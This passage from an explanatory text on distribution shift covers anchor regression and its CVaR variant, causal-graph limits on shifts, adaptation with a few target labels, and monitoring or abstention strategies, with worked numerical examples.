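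Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ w_e μ_e(b)².

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary mean squared error. A larger γ penalises coefficients that predict too high in some environments and too low in others.

Suppose sicker patients get higher doses of a drug, and both the illness and the drug cause fatigue. The records contain the dose and the fatigue but not the severity of the illness:

dose = hospital's habit + severity + noise

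fatigue = β × dose + severity + noise.

All the terms on the right other than the dose are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression gives a slope of β + 1/3, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. At a hospital that gives everyone five extra units, the same dose indicates a milder illness, so p(y|x) has changed even though the drug works as before. Anchor regression gives a slope of β + 1/(2 + γ). The table gives the mean squared error at three new hospitals.

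| Method | No extra dose | 5 extra units | 10 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.56 | 4.33 | 12.67 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 25 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| Anchor regression, very large γ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training minimises the highest expected squared error over a set of shifts. In this example, the set contains all shifts of up to √γ units, so with γ = 25, the error is at most 1.96 for up to five extra units. With several variables, the set is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where the training environments differed more. Guarding against these shifts raises the error at hospitals that have not shifted.

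The guarantee requires every variable to depend linearly on the others, and a new environment may only add a constant to some of them. If a new formulation doubles the drug's effect, β itself changes and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the directions in which the training environments differed. The analyst still has to choose γ, much as a shop has to choose the radius of its uncertainty set.

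Rare shifts cause a further problem because anchor regression averages over environments. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which nine-tenths of the data come from environments that shift one input by 1 unit in either direction, and the rest come from environments that shift another input by 3 units. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both inputs, so the ellipsoid is a circle. Anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts, but then it also guards against 3-unit shifts in the first input, which never occurred.

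Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with the *conditional value at risk*, CVaR, which is the average over the worst share α of the environments:

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the protected set in the example becomes a diamond that extends 1 unit along the first input and 3 along the second. In general, if α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment and γ is at least 1, the set includes every training shift and every mixture of them. Assuming the same linear structure as before, Londschien proves that the objective equals the worst-case squared error over this set.

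Unlike group DRO, this method does not give an environment more weight just because its outcomes are noisy, since only the average errors enter the worst-case term. Minimax regret is also meant to avoid this, but it may not remove noise whose effect depends on the model's coefficients. However, the new method's guarantee assumes average noise, so the error in an unusually noisy environment can exceed the bound even if the set includes its shift. Small environments can also look shifted by chance and get too much weight. When the shifts form an ellipsoid, the new method is no better than ordinary anchor regression with a suitable γ, and its estimates vary more between samples.

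Londschien tested the method by predicting New York taxi fares. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019, with 261 pick-up zones as environments, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while the average error stayed similar. Linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks all showed this pattern, although the theorem covers only linear models. Londschien matched the models by their average error in April, which an analyst in July could not have done, so the test shows that better settings existed but not how to find them in advance.

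### Changes marked on a causal graph

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, start from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An expert marks the variables Z whose distribution may change, such as patients' ages when a model moves from a city hospital to a rural one. The adversary may change the distribution of Z up to a chosen limit, and everything else keeps its source distribution given Z. Purely causal methods usually allow changes of any size, while a divergence set over all the data also allows changes that the expert considers impossible. Singh and colleagues limit both which variables may change and by how much, to avoid the excess caution of either approach.

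They apply the idea to policy evaluation as well as prediction. Suppose a new treatment policy would succeed for 80 per cent of younger patients and 50 per cent of older ones, and older patients make up a fifth of the source. The expected success rate is 74 per cent. If the adversary can at most double the share of any age group, the worst case is 68 per cent. If it can double the weight of any individual patient, it doubles the weight of those whose treatment would fail, and the worst case falls to 48 per cent.

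The tighter figure of 68 per cent depends on the graph. Singh and colleagues assume that the records include every common cause of the variables in the graph, and that the marked variables have no causes within it. These assumptions let them compute the worst case from source data alone. If the model uses all the marked variables as inputs, p(y|x) does not change and the method protects against covariate shift. If the model cannot use age, the relation between its remaining inputs and the outcome may change with the mix of ages. The method can protect against this change because the source records include age. It cannot protect against changes caused by a variable missing from the records, such as Liu and colleagues suspect in census data.

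### Labels, monitoring and asking

A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can collect some target labels. In the two-worlds example, a single labelled picture of a bright shape at night would tell the worlds apart. Real shifts are less clear-cut, and the number of labels needed depends on what the labels are used for.

A random sample of labelled target cases is enough to detect a fall in accuracy, without any assumption about the shift. If accuracy falls from 81 to 71 per cent, roughly the fall between California and Puerto Rico, about 150 labels give a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. With 32 labels, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so a 10-point fall could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

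Fewer labels can still improve a model. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on 7,650 pairs of US states, using the three census datasets. They wrote each person's record as text, used a language model to turn it into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers in the source state. They then continued training with 32 labelled people from the target state. On the insurance data, this raised performance by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts.

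They also counted how often their approach beat every method that used the original table, among pairs where the best method led by more than one point. With the extra training, it did so in 86 per cent of such pairs for income, 86 per cent for moving house and 56 per cent for insurance. Without it, the figures were 85, 78 and 45 per cent. Both versions need target labels, since even the one without extra training used 32 to choose its configuration. With a fixed total of 64 labels, using half for training and half for choosing the configuration did significantly better on two of the three datasets than using all 64 for the choice.

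Whose labels a user collects also matters. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. Choosing them from the group where the two places differed most improved accuracy more than choosing them at random, across five types of model. But finding that group also took labelled data from Puerto Rico, so the method needed more than 250 labels in total. Liu and colleagues also warn that collecting extra data on particular groups can raise privacy concerns. A few hundred labels can also serve other purposes, such as resetting the threshold for prediction sets.

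Monitoring only the inputs reveals changes in p(x) but cannot detect the more dangerous disease variant. Monitoring the outcomes can detect it, but with a delay that depends on the task. A taxi company learns within hours how long a ride took, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Amodei and colleagues discuss a way to estimate the error rate without labels, by making assumptions about the errors. Suppose a car has three detectors whose errors are independent, and each is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not a pedestrian is present. Any two of them then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. If agreement between every pair falls to 58 per cent, their accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent, assuming they still do better than chance. This works even if the new pictures look nothing like the old ones, since the method only has to detect a high error rate.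 But if fog makes all three overlook the same pedestrian, their errors are no longer independent, and they will agree even though all three are wrong.

A system can also abstain and ask a person to decide. If it abstains when r(x) is low, it will catch unfamiliar inputs, but it will keep answering when a familiar input now leads to a different outcome. The income model's training data included plenty of graduate managers in California, so this rule would rarely make it abstain on those in Puerto Rico.

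The cases that a system hands over also give a biased estimate of its accuracy, because they exclude all its confident answers. A clinic that refers the least certain tenth of 20,000 cases to a doctor learns nothing about the other 18,000. If the doctor also reviews a random 1 per cent of those, the clinic gets 180 more labels, enough to detect a ten-point fall in accuracy among the confident predictions. When there is no time to ask a person, the system needs a cautious default action that its designers chose in advance.
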